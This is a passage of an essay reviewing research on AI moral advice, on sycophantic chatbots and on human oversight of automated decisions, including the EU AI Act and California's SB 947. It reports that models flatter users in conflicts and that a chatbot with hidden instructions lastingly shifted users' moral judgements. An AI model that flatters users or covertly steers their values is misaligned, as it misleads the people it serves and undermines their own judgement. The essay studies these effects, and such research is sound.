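| From a "moral advisor", with an argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| From a "moral advisor", without one | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The argument made no statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think people find dilemmas distressing and take any advice as an easy way to escape them. They also suspect people settle on a judgement first and find reasons for it later. Participants who followed ChatGPT saw it as less of a moral authority than the "moral advisor", yet they rated the same advice as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT.

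Landes and colleagues got a similar result with everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. Participants chatted with a language model that gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have been less persuasive. In another of their studies, the model first gave some participants inappropriate, rambling answers, but this did not affect how far they followed its moral advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

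These results fit deference, but they don't prove it. Nearly everyone can think of the argument for saving five lives instead of one, so the words "push him" may be enough to bring it to mind. The person would then be responding to a reason the adviser hadn't stated. A better test would use a reason that few people would think of themselves, such as the exception in the engineers' disclosure rule. If "tell the city" alone persuaded engineers just as effectively as advice that cited the exception, deference would be the more likely explanation.

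Human and AI advice had about the same influence in all four of Wolff's studies. When Landes and colleagues attributed the same advice to either a language model or a human philosopher, participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy but followed both equally. Critics of AI advice often blame automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, as when a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the patient's chart shows that it is far too high. This bias would lead people to follow a machine where they would question a person, and these experiments found no such difference.

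People seem to check moral advice poorly, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. This matters more with chatbots because they cost little and are available at any hour, so people can consult them on decisions they would once have made alone. A single chatbot also advises many people at once. ChatGPT's contradictory answers in 2022 pushed readers in different directions, but a model that nearly always favors the same option, as several did when Hubbard and colleagues gave them tragic trade-offs, would push everyone the same way.

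### Distrust is weak protection

People might still be safe if they distrusted machines enough to ignore their advice, and many say they distrust them. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In one dilemma, a person hiding in a cellar with others must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find them all. Participants read advice from either a human expert or an AI, with the same justification from each.

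Participants trusted the AI less than a human adviser, were less willing to rely on it in future and would blame somebody more for following its advice. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human adviser, which suggests they saw their agreement as a fluke.

Participants also tended to distrust advisers who gave utilitarian advice, whether human or AI, partly because they disagreed with it. After Myers and Everett adjusted for each participant's own view, participants still trusted advisers less for recommending that someone be killed. This loss of trust was larger for human advisers than for AI ones, perhaps because participants expected an AI to be utilitarian anyway. After the same adjustment, advisers did not lose trust for recommending that someone help strangers over family, such as by spending a week building houses for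 a charity instead of keeping a housebound mother company. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could be useful for raising options that would make people think less of a human adviser who mentioned them.

In the last study, 377 participants compared four advisers on a dilemma in which an armed man tells James that unless he kills one colleague at random, a bomb will kill the other five. One variant replaced James with Julie, which shouldn't affect the answer, and another had the bomb threaten about 1,000 people, which might. One adviser always recommended killing, and one never did. A third changed its answer only when the number of people rose, and the fourth only when James became Julie. Participants agreed about as much with the adviser that responded to the numbers as with the one that never recommended killing, but they trusted the latter more. Designers who make an adviser respond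 to morally relevant differences may therefore make people trust it less.

However, people's stated trust in an adviser is a poor guide to how much its advice influences them. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but they still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

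The distrust may also fade once people see what a model writes. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) followed up the Wharton comparison of GPT-4 with the "Ethicist" column in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five letters to the column. The first group, which saw only the letters, preferred a human expert's advice to ChatGPT's 72.6% of the time. That figure was 53.2% in the second group, which read both answers with the sources named, and 46.3% in the third, which read both without knowing the sources.

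The largest drop is the hardest to interpret because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the other two said which of two answers was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain part of the drop. The comparison between the second and third groups is cleaner and shows that naming the sources reduced preference for the AI's answers by about seven percentage points.

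Each person in the experiment was in only one group, and nobody's trust was tracked over time, so the experiment can't show that people trust AI more the more they are exposed to it, which is the summary given in Knowledge at Wharton's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026). For four of the 20 letters, including one about moving unattended beach gear, people chose the AI less often if they had read its advice. In those cases, the columnist had given clear instructions and GPT-4's reply was more abstract.

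### Advice that takes the user's side

Suppose Paul shouts at Anna about the care home and then asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters its users, would tell him his anger was understandable and that Anna should have listened. He may feel better and be less inclined to call her.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on conflicts of this kind. People who got flattering advice from a model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than people whose model didn't flatter them, by 28% in a study with a hypothetical chat and 10% in one with a live chat. The live figure is probably the better guide to how chatbots affect their users.

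The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be how flattery does harm. Paul could think carefully about everything the chatbot wrote and still go wrong, because it left out Anna's side of the quarrel. The assistance claim therefore holds only if users deliberate and have the right things to deliberate about.

Users rated the flattering model's answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. This is a problem for anyone who judges a moral assistant by whether people like its advice. It is also a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings, because that training could reinforce the answers that keep Paul from apologizing.

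### Whether the effects last

A change in someone's moral judgement matters more if it lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. About two weeks later, 47 of them returned and rated the acts again.

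| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot avoided moral topics | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted, but the study doesn't show that they grew. Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, yet the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant.

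Part of the change might have happened even without the chatbot's arguments. People who give an extreme rating often give a less extreme one the next time, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral conversations covered acts with both high and low ratings, so opposite drifts could cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that sometimes argued for a more extreme rating would be more convincing.

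Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because finding a chatbot convincing isn't the same as failing to notice its attempt to influence. Ordinary assistants also don't have instructions to change their users' morals, so the experiment is better evidence of what a company or government could do with an assistant than of what assistants normally do.

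Some philosophers worry more about people losing the ability to judge than about any one judgement. Landes and colleagues cite Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, for the idea of moral deskilling. People learn to judge well through practice, so if they hand enough of their moral decisions to machines, they may lose the skill, or never acquire it if they start young. They would then struggle to notice the machine's mistakes, which a human decision-maker is supposed to catch.

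The argument is plausible, but it depends on what the assistant replaces. If Anna would otherwise have talked the problem through with Paul, she gets less practice by using the assistant, but half an hour of its questions gives her more practice than signing the forms without much thought.

None of these experiments can settle the matter, because none measured moral skill over months of use. Most recorded one judgement about strangers in a short vignette, a few minutes after the advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, used a single type of dilemma and fixed recommendations, and it calls for studies of repeated advice.

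It's hard to say whether the vignettes overstate or understate how easily AI advice would sway someone like Anna. She knows far more about her mother than any participant knows about the stranger on the bridge, and she has more reason to think hard, so she may be harder to sway. But she is also tired and afraid of getting it wrong, and if Krügel and colleagues are right, people in that state welcome any way out of the dilemma.

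### What might keep people thinking

The simplest safeguard is to tell people when advice comes from an AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective and lower in quality when they knew its source than when they thought another person had written it. But in the trolley experiments, knowing that ChatGPT was the adviser made almost no difference to how far people followed the advice. People should still know when they are talking to a machine, but knowing won't necessarily make them think harder.

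Designers could also choose whether users see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. People tend to stay close to whatever answer they start from, which is called anchoring. If Anna first reads "care home", she may spend her time looking for reasons to agree. If she writes down her own answer first, anchoring could work in her favor, since people who have already made an estimate tend to give advice too little weight. The Socratic assistant starts with the user's own answer.

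In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a moral decision, received advice, and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their decision when the advice opposed it, especially in everyday dilemmas. So deciding first doesn't stop advice from swaying people, but it at least lets them see that they have changed their minds, which participants in the trolley experiments couldn't check.

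A third option is to give users advice on both sides. In Wolff's third study, participants received advice from a human and an AI at the same time. When the two agreed, participants mostly did what they recommended. When they disagreed, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not by who had given it. That looks more like deliberation, because someone given two opposite recommendations can't follow both. But it doesn't prove that participants reasoned better, since people may find advice helpful because it suits them.

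Other safeguards are still proposals. In 2023 Krügel and colleagues suggested that chatbots should decline to take a moral stance and present the arguments on both sides. They later reported that ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, but they doubt that a chatbot will recognize every moral problem. A user who asks how to word a confidential report, for example, may not mention the dangerous wiring. They also want to teach people about the limits of chatbots and encourage the habit of asking for opposing arguments, though their experiments didn't test whether such lessons work.

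The experiments described here didn't test the Socratic assistant either, although it is the design most directly intended to keep its user thinking. Researchers could test it by giving three groups of people problems that leave out an important fact. One group would get questions from the assistant, another would get a recommendation, and the third would get no help. Researchers could then count how many people in each group asked for the missing fact, and measure how well each group handled a new problem without help a month later.

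## Who should make the decision

Suppose a program gave better answers to moral questions than almost anyone. Anna and Paul could tell it about their mother, and it could book the care home or hire the carers itself. The hardness results give no reason to expect people to do better than such a program. Anyone who still wants Anna and Paul to decide needs a reason that doesn't depend on the quality of the answer.

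### Someone who answers for the decision

When a decision goes badly, the people it harmed can demand an explanation, an apology or compensation. If Ruth is miserable in a care home that Anna chose, Anna can explain herself to her mother and try to make up for it. A program can print an apology, but it has nothing to lose if Ruth rejects the apology. Rivelli's argument ultimately rested on the claim that only people can take responsibility for a moral judgement.

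*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) raises the same concern. It cites Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller's view that designers should keep responsibility "tethered to humans". It also describes Corti, an AI system that uses a caller's breathing and speech during an emergency call to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack. The operator sees the estimate, decides what to do and keeps all the responsibility.

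But people can answer for decisions they didn't make. A dog's owner answers for its bites, and a hospital answers for a pump that gives the wrong dose. A hospital's managers can also accept responsibility in advance for certain decisions made by a program, provided they can test the program and switch it off. So the argument from responsibility justifies limits on how people use machines, but it doesn't show that a person must make every decision.

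The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when someone deserves an explanation. If a hospital's program learned its rule from examples, the hospital may blame the developer, and the developer may say that nobody could have predicted the result. A law can settle who pays, as laws on defective products often do. But money is a poor substitute for an explanation when a patient wants to know why she was passed over for treatment. She needs someone who can give the reason and reconsider the decision.

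### Who is entitled to decide

Your best friend may know better than you do whom you should marry, but she has no right to choose for you. Philosophers call the right to take part in a decision "standing", and good judgement alone doesn't give someone that right. Ruth has standing in the decision about where she will live, but neither a stranger with a doctorate in ethics nor a program does, however good the advice.

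Decisions that bind a whole community also raise the question of legitimacy. People who voted against a tax can still accept it as legitimate because they had a vote and will get another. They could fairly object if a wise outsider imposed the same tax, even if it was the best tax possible.

However, people with standing to make a decision can hand it over. Anna and Paul could toss a coin for their mother's ring, even though a coin has no standing. They could also agree with Ruth to do whatever the program recommends. A machine's decision can therefore be legitimate, but only if the people affected authorize the machine and can withdraw that authority later.

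This condition is hard to meet when people have no real alternative. A patient who needs a kidney will sign any form she is given, so her signature is weak evidence that she accepts how the hospital chooses recipients. A public debate about the rule, before anyone knows who will need a kidney, would give better grounds for calling it legitimate.

### Acting on reasons you understand

People who follow moral advice without grasping the reasons for it may do the right thing and still lack something. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that they lack moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Suppose Engineer A believes that he should tell the city about the wiring because the tenants could die. To understand why he should, he must be able to:

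1. follow someone else's explanation of why he should tell the city;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. work out from the danger to the tenants that he should tell the city;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a gas leak;
5. give the right reason when someone tells him that he should report the wiring;
6. give the right reason when someone tells him what to do about the gas leak.

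An engineer who merely obeyed the instruction "tell the city" might have none of these abilities, and he would need to ask again about the gas leak.

Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of an act, because moral worth depends on doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he didn't choose the act for the reasons that make it right, so in her view it has no moral worth.

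Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, even if only the doctor knows how it works. Markovits thinks that someone who follows good moral advice can likewise act for the right reasons. Hills replies that this makes it hard to explain what the adviser has and the follower lacks. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also objects to Hills, arguing that the abilities she describes leave out the importance of first-hand experience. Paul may know from years of visiting his mother that a move would be cruel, though he can't explain it well to Anna.

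Even if Hills is right, moral worth matters much more to Engineer A than to the tenants, who mainly want somebody to warn them. Hills also accepts that some people do better to defer to others. Her example, from Karen Jones, is Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing it in less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should have taken the word of the women who pointed it out. If a program were reliable about a kind of case that Engineer A tends to get wrong, he could defer to it for the same reason.

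Hills's argument also applies to people who defer to a priest or a professor, so it isn't an objection to machines in particular. It also counts against a moral assistant if the user simply does what the assistant recommends. But Hills doesn't object to taking advice and talking problems through, since people exercise their understanding when they do. Her argument therefore favors assistants that give reasons or ask questions over ones that only give verdicts.

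### Does anyone need moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the people who want to build moral machines should have to justify doing so. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral situations without real-time human input and goes beyond questions of safety. They say the literature contains six reasons for building one, though they discuss seven.

| Reason for building moral machines | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's reply |
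|---|---|
| They are inevitable | Corti does life-and-death work without a moral role |
| They would prevent harm | An elevator door needs a sensor, not a conscience |
| Robots are becoming too complex to predict | Designers can limit where robots work, as a program that plays only Go is harmless |
| The public would trust them | Designers can't call robots unpredictable and also ask people to trust them |
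| They could refuse immoral orders | The right response depends on context, and refusals limit people's freedom |
| They would reason better than people | Nobody can show this without a known standard of moral truth |
| Building them would teach us about morality | People don't reason by ethical theories, so programming a theory reveals little about them |

They conclude that governments and academics should place a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

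The elevator reply works because a door that stops harms nobody, but some machines have no harmless option. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, imagine a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They think engineers could probably build a crude version now, though they leave open whether anyone should. A car without this program would still hit someone, and its designers would still have chosen, perhaps without noticing, to keep it in its lane.

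Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the designers made the moral decision and the car only carries it out. The disagreement is then partly about what "artificial moral agent" means. In a joint response, the machine ethicists Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) use the term both for machines designed to behave ethically and for machines designed to avoid unethical consequences. That definition is so broad that it nearly includes a safe elevator.

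One of the critics' examples also supports giving machines better moral judgement. A woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyzer and won't start. The device fails her because it follows one rule and can't detect an emergency. A machine with better judgement might have let her drive, although it might also have let a drunk driver who lied about a violent partner do the same.

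Their demand for a standard of moral truth seems too strict. People can tell that a careful nurse makes better decisions than a drunk one without settling whether moral truths exist. Formosa and Ryan point out that every plausible ethical theory condemns killing for fun, and that people broadly agree on the rules of war and on some principles of medical ethics. They want to ask which moral machines to use, where, and for what purpose, instead of arguing for or against them in general.

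### The case for letting machines decide

Human decision-makers have serious faults of their own. Giubilini and Savulescu propose only an advisor, but much of what they write about people is also an argument for deciders. They describe three kinds of failure:

- People overlook information or misjudge it. Someone who fears an outcome tends to think it more likely than it is.
- People fail to apply their own principles. Racist intuitions can distort the judgements of people who sincerely believe in equality.
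- People know what they should do and don't do it. Low blood sugar, for example, can make someone aggressive who opposes violence.

They add that governments used military quarantines against plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s but not against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which caused more illness and death. (The comparison is imperfect, because mosquitoes spread malaria and a quarantine would do little to stop it.)

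An AI advisor can't do much about the last kind of failure, since a person who lacks the will to do the right thing can ignore good advice. A machine that makes the decision itself would act anyway. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar case for military robots, arguing that they would not rape or pillage after taking a village.

A machine can also be consistent in ways that people can't. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that consistency is good only if the machine is right, and a prejudiced program would indeed repeat its prejudice in every case. But its owner can test it on a thousand pairs of applicants who differ only in race and then correct it. A human manager can't be tested as reliably, because her judgements vary with how tired she is.

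Some decisions are also too numerous for people to review. A social network that makes a million decisions a day about which posts to remove would need about 10,400 people working eight-hour days to spend five minutes on each decision. People could review appeals and a random sample instead, but a program would then settle nearly all cases.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to reserve every moral decision for people. Snoswell and colleagues argue that such agents must reason about ethics as they work unless they are restricted so tightly that their designers can anticipate every moral problem. Suppose Engineer A's firm uses an agent to answer its email, and the buyer of the apartment building asks whether the wiring is safe. The agent could send the confidential report, refuse, reply vaguely or ask Engineer A. Asking him would leave the decision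 to a person, but the agent would first have to recognize that an ordinary-looking email raised a moral problem.

This is a good argument for giving agents some moral competence, but it doesn't show that present agents have enough. Snoswell and colleagues report that a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. Most of the evidence is also indirect, because all but eight of the 69 papers they surveyed asked models about problems that a human would face. Until there are better tests, a firm has good reason to let its agent stop and ask too often.

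### Approval without judgement

A common compromise is to have a machine propose decisions and a person approve them. Under this arrangement, a manager might have to review 200 proposed dismissals in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. Her screen shows a name, a score and a button. If she refuses one, she has to write to her boss to explain why, but she doesn't have to explain an approval.

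The program's output settles who loses their job, so by the definitions that separate assistants from deciders, the program is the decider and the manager is one in name only. This may be worse than openly automating the decision, because the employees will believe that someone considered their cases, and the company can blame the manager for mistakes she had no chance of catching.

To exercise real judgement, she would need enough time to read the file and hear the employee's side. She would need information beyond the score, including some that the program didn't use, because otherwise she could only repeat its reasoning. She would also need the authority to refuse without asking permission or damaging her career.

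To check whether she has these things, the company can slip some invented cases with obvious mistakes into her queue and see how many she catches. Counting her refusals isn't enough, because a 99% approval rate could mean that she is clicking without reading or that the program is very good. If she approves most of the invented cases too, the company should give her more time or stop claiming that a person makes the decision.

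### Braking a car and allocating a kidney

A person can't review an emergency stop in time. Suppose a child steps into the road 20 meters ahead of a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 21 meters in that time, so she hits the child before she touches the brake. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds covers about 3 meters, and firm braking stops the car in another 12.

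People can still make the moral decisions beforehand. A system that brakes at the slightest sign of danger will sometimes stop for a plastic bag and may be hit from behind, while one that waits for stronger evidence will hit more pedestrians. Engineers and regulators can spend months deciding how to balance these risks, then test the result and take responsibility for it. People can also decide in advance whether a car should count pedestrians and steer toward the smaller group. The public has a stronger claim to take part in that decision because anyone could be in the smaller group.

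Allocating a kidney is different because surgeons have hours to decide rather than seconds. But many patients want the same organ, and each can fairly demand that the hospital judge them all by the same rule. If a surgeon could choose freely at 3 a.m., tiredness and a liking for certain patients would affect the choice. This is a reason to put most of the human judgement into the rule, which patients, doctors and the public can debate in advance. In the United States, a computer already ranks patients for donated organs under a published policy, and the transplant team decides whether to accept an organ for its patient.

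The surgeon should be able to depart from the ranking when he has information that the program lacks, for example, that the first patient developed an infection that evening. He should record the reason so that others can check it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, California has passed a law with a similar aim, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

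### Dismissing an employee

Of the three decisions, dismissing an employee has the clearest case for a human decision-maker. Employers rarely need to dismiss anyone within seconds, and the employee often knows something the data leaves out. Suppose a warehouse program recommends dismissing Maria because she was among the slowest 5% of workers last month. She was slow because her scanner was faulty, and a ten-minute conversation would reveal this. She also deserves a reason from somebody who can change the decision.

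This situation is also common. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools only monitor or evaluate workers and don't dismiss them.

The European Union's AI Act classes several uses of AI as "high-risk", including its use in employment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, but two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

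This rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for employment systems on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. (The Act leaves cars mostly to separate laws on vehicle safety.)

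California's law, SB 947, is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from using automated systems to break labor or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights. Its rules on human review cover only the discipline and dismissal of employees. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, quotes his complaint that the earlier bill burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".

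*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her. If a case reaches court and the employer clearly used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

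| What real judgement requires | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Information | The overseer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | The reviewer uses the system's own data or other evidence, such as witness interviews |
| Authority to refuse | The overseer can disregard or reverse any output | The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading |

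Both laws could still permit the manager with 200 cases a day. Article 14 mainly governs how developers build a system, and even a well-designed override button is useless to someone with no time to think. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause people to rely too much on machines. Article 26 of the Act does require employers and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so much will depend on whether regulators count time as support.

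California's law is weak on evidence because the reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data that the system used. In Maria's case, data from the faulty scanner would then support the wrong conclusion that she was slow. The law doesn't require the reviewer to speak to her before the dismissal, so she has no guaranteed part in the decision. An employer and a union can waive the law in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. This gives workers as a group some say in how much a machine decides, which Maria doesn't have on her own.

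The reviewer's power to refuse is also limited. If she learns about the scanner, she can call the output misleading, and the employer can't use it. But if the data is accurate and complete, SB 947 doesn't let her stop a dismissal just because she thinks it's too harsh for an employee with 20 good years of service.
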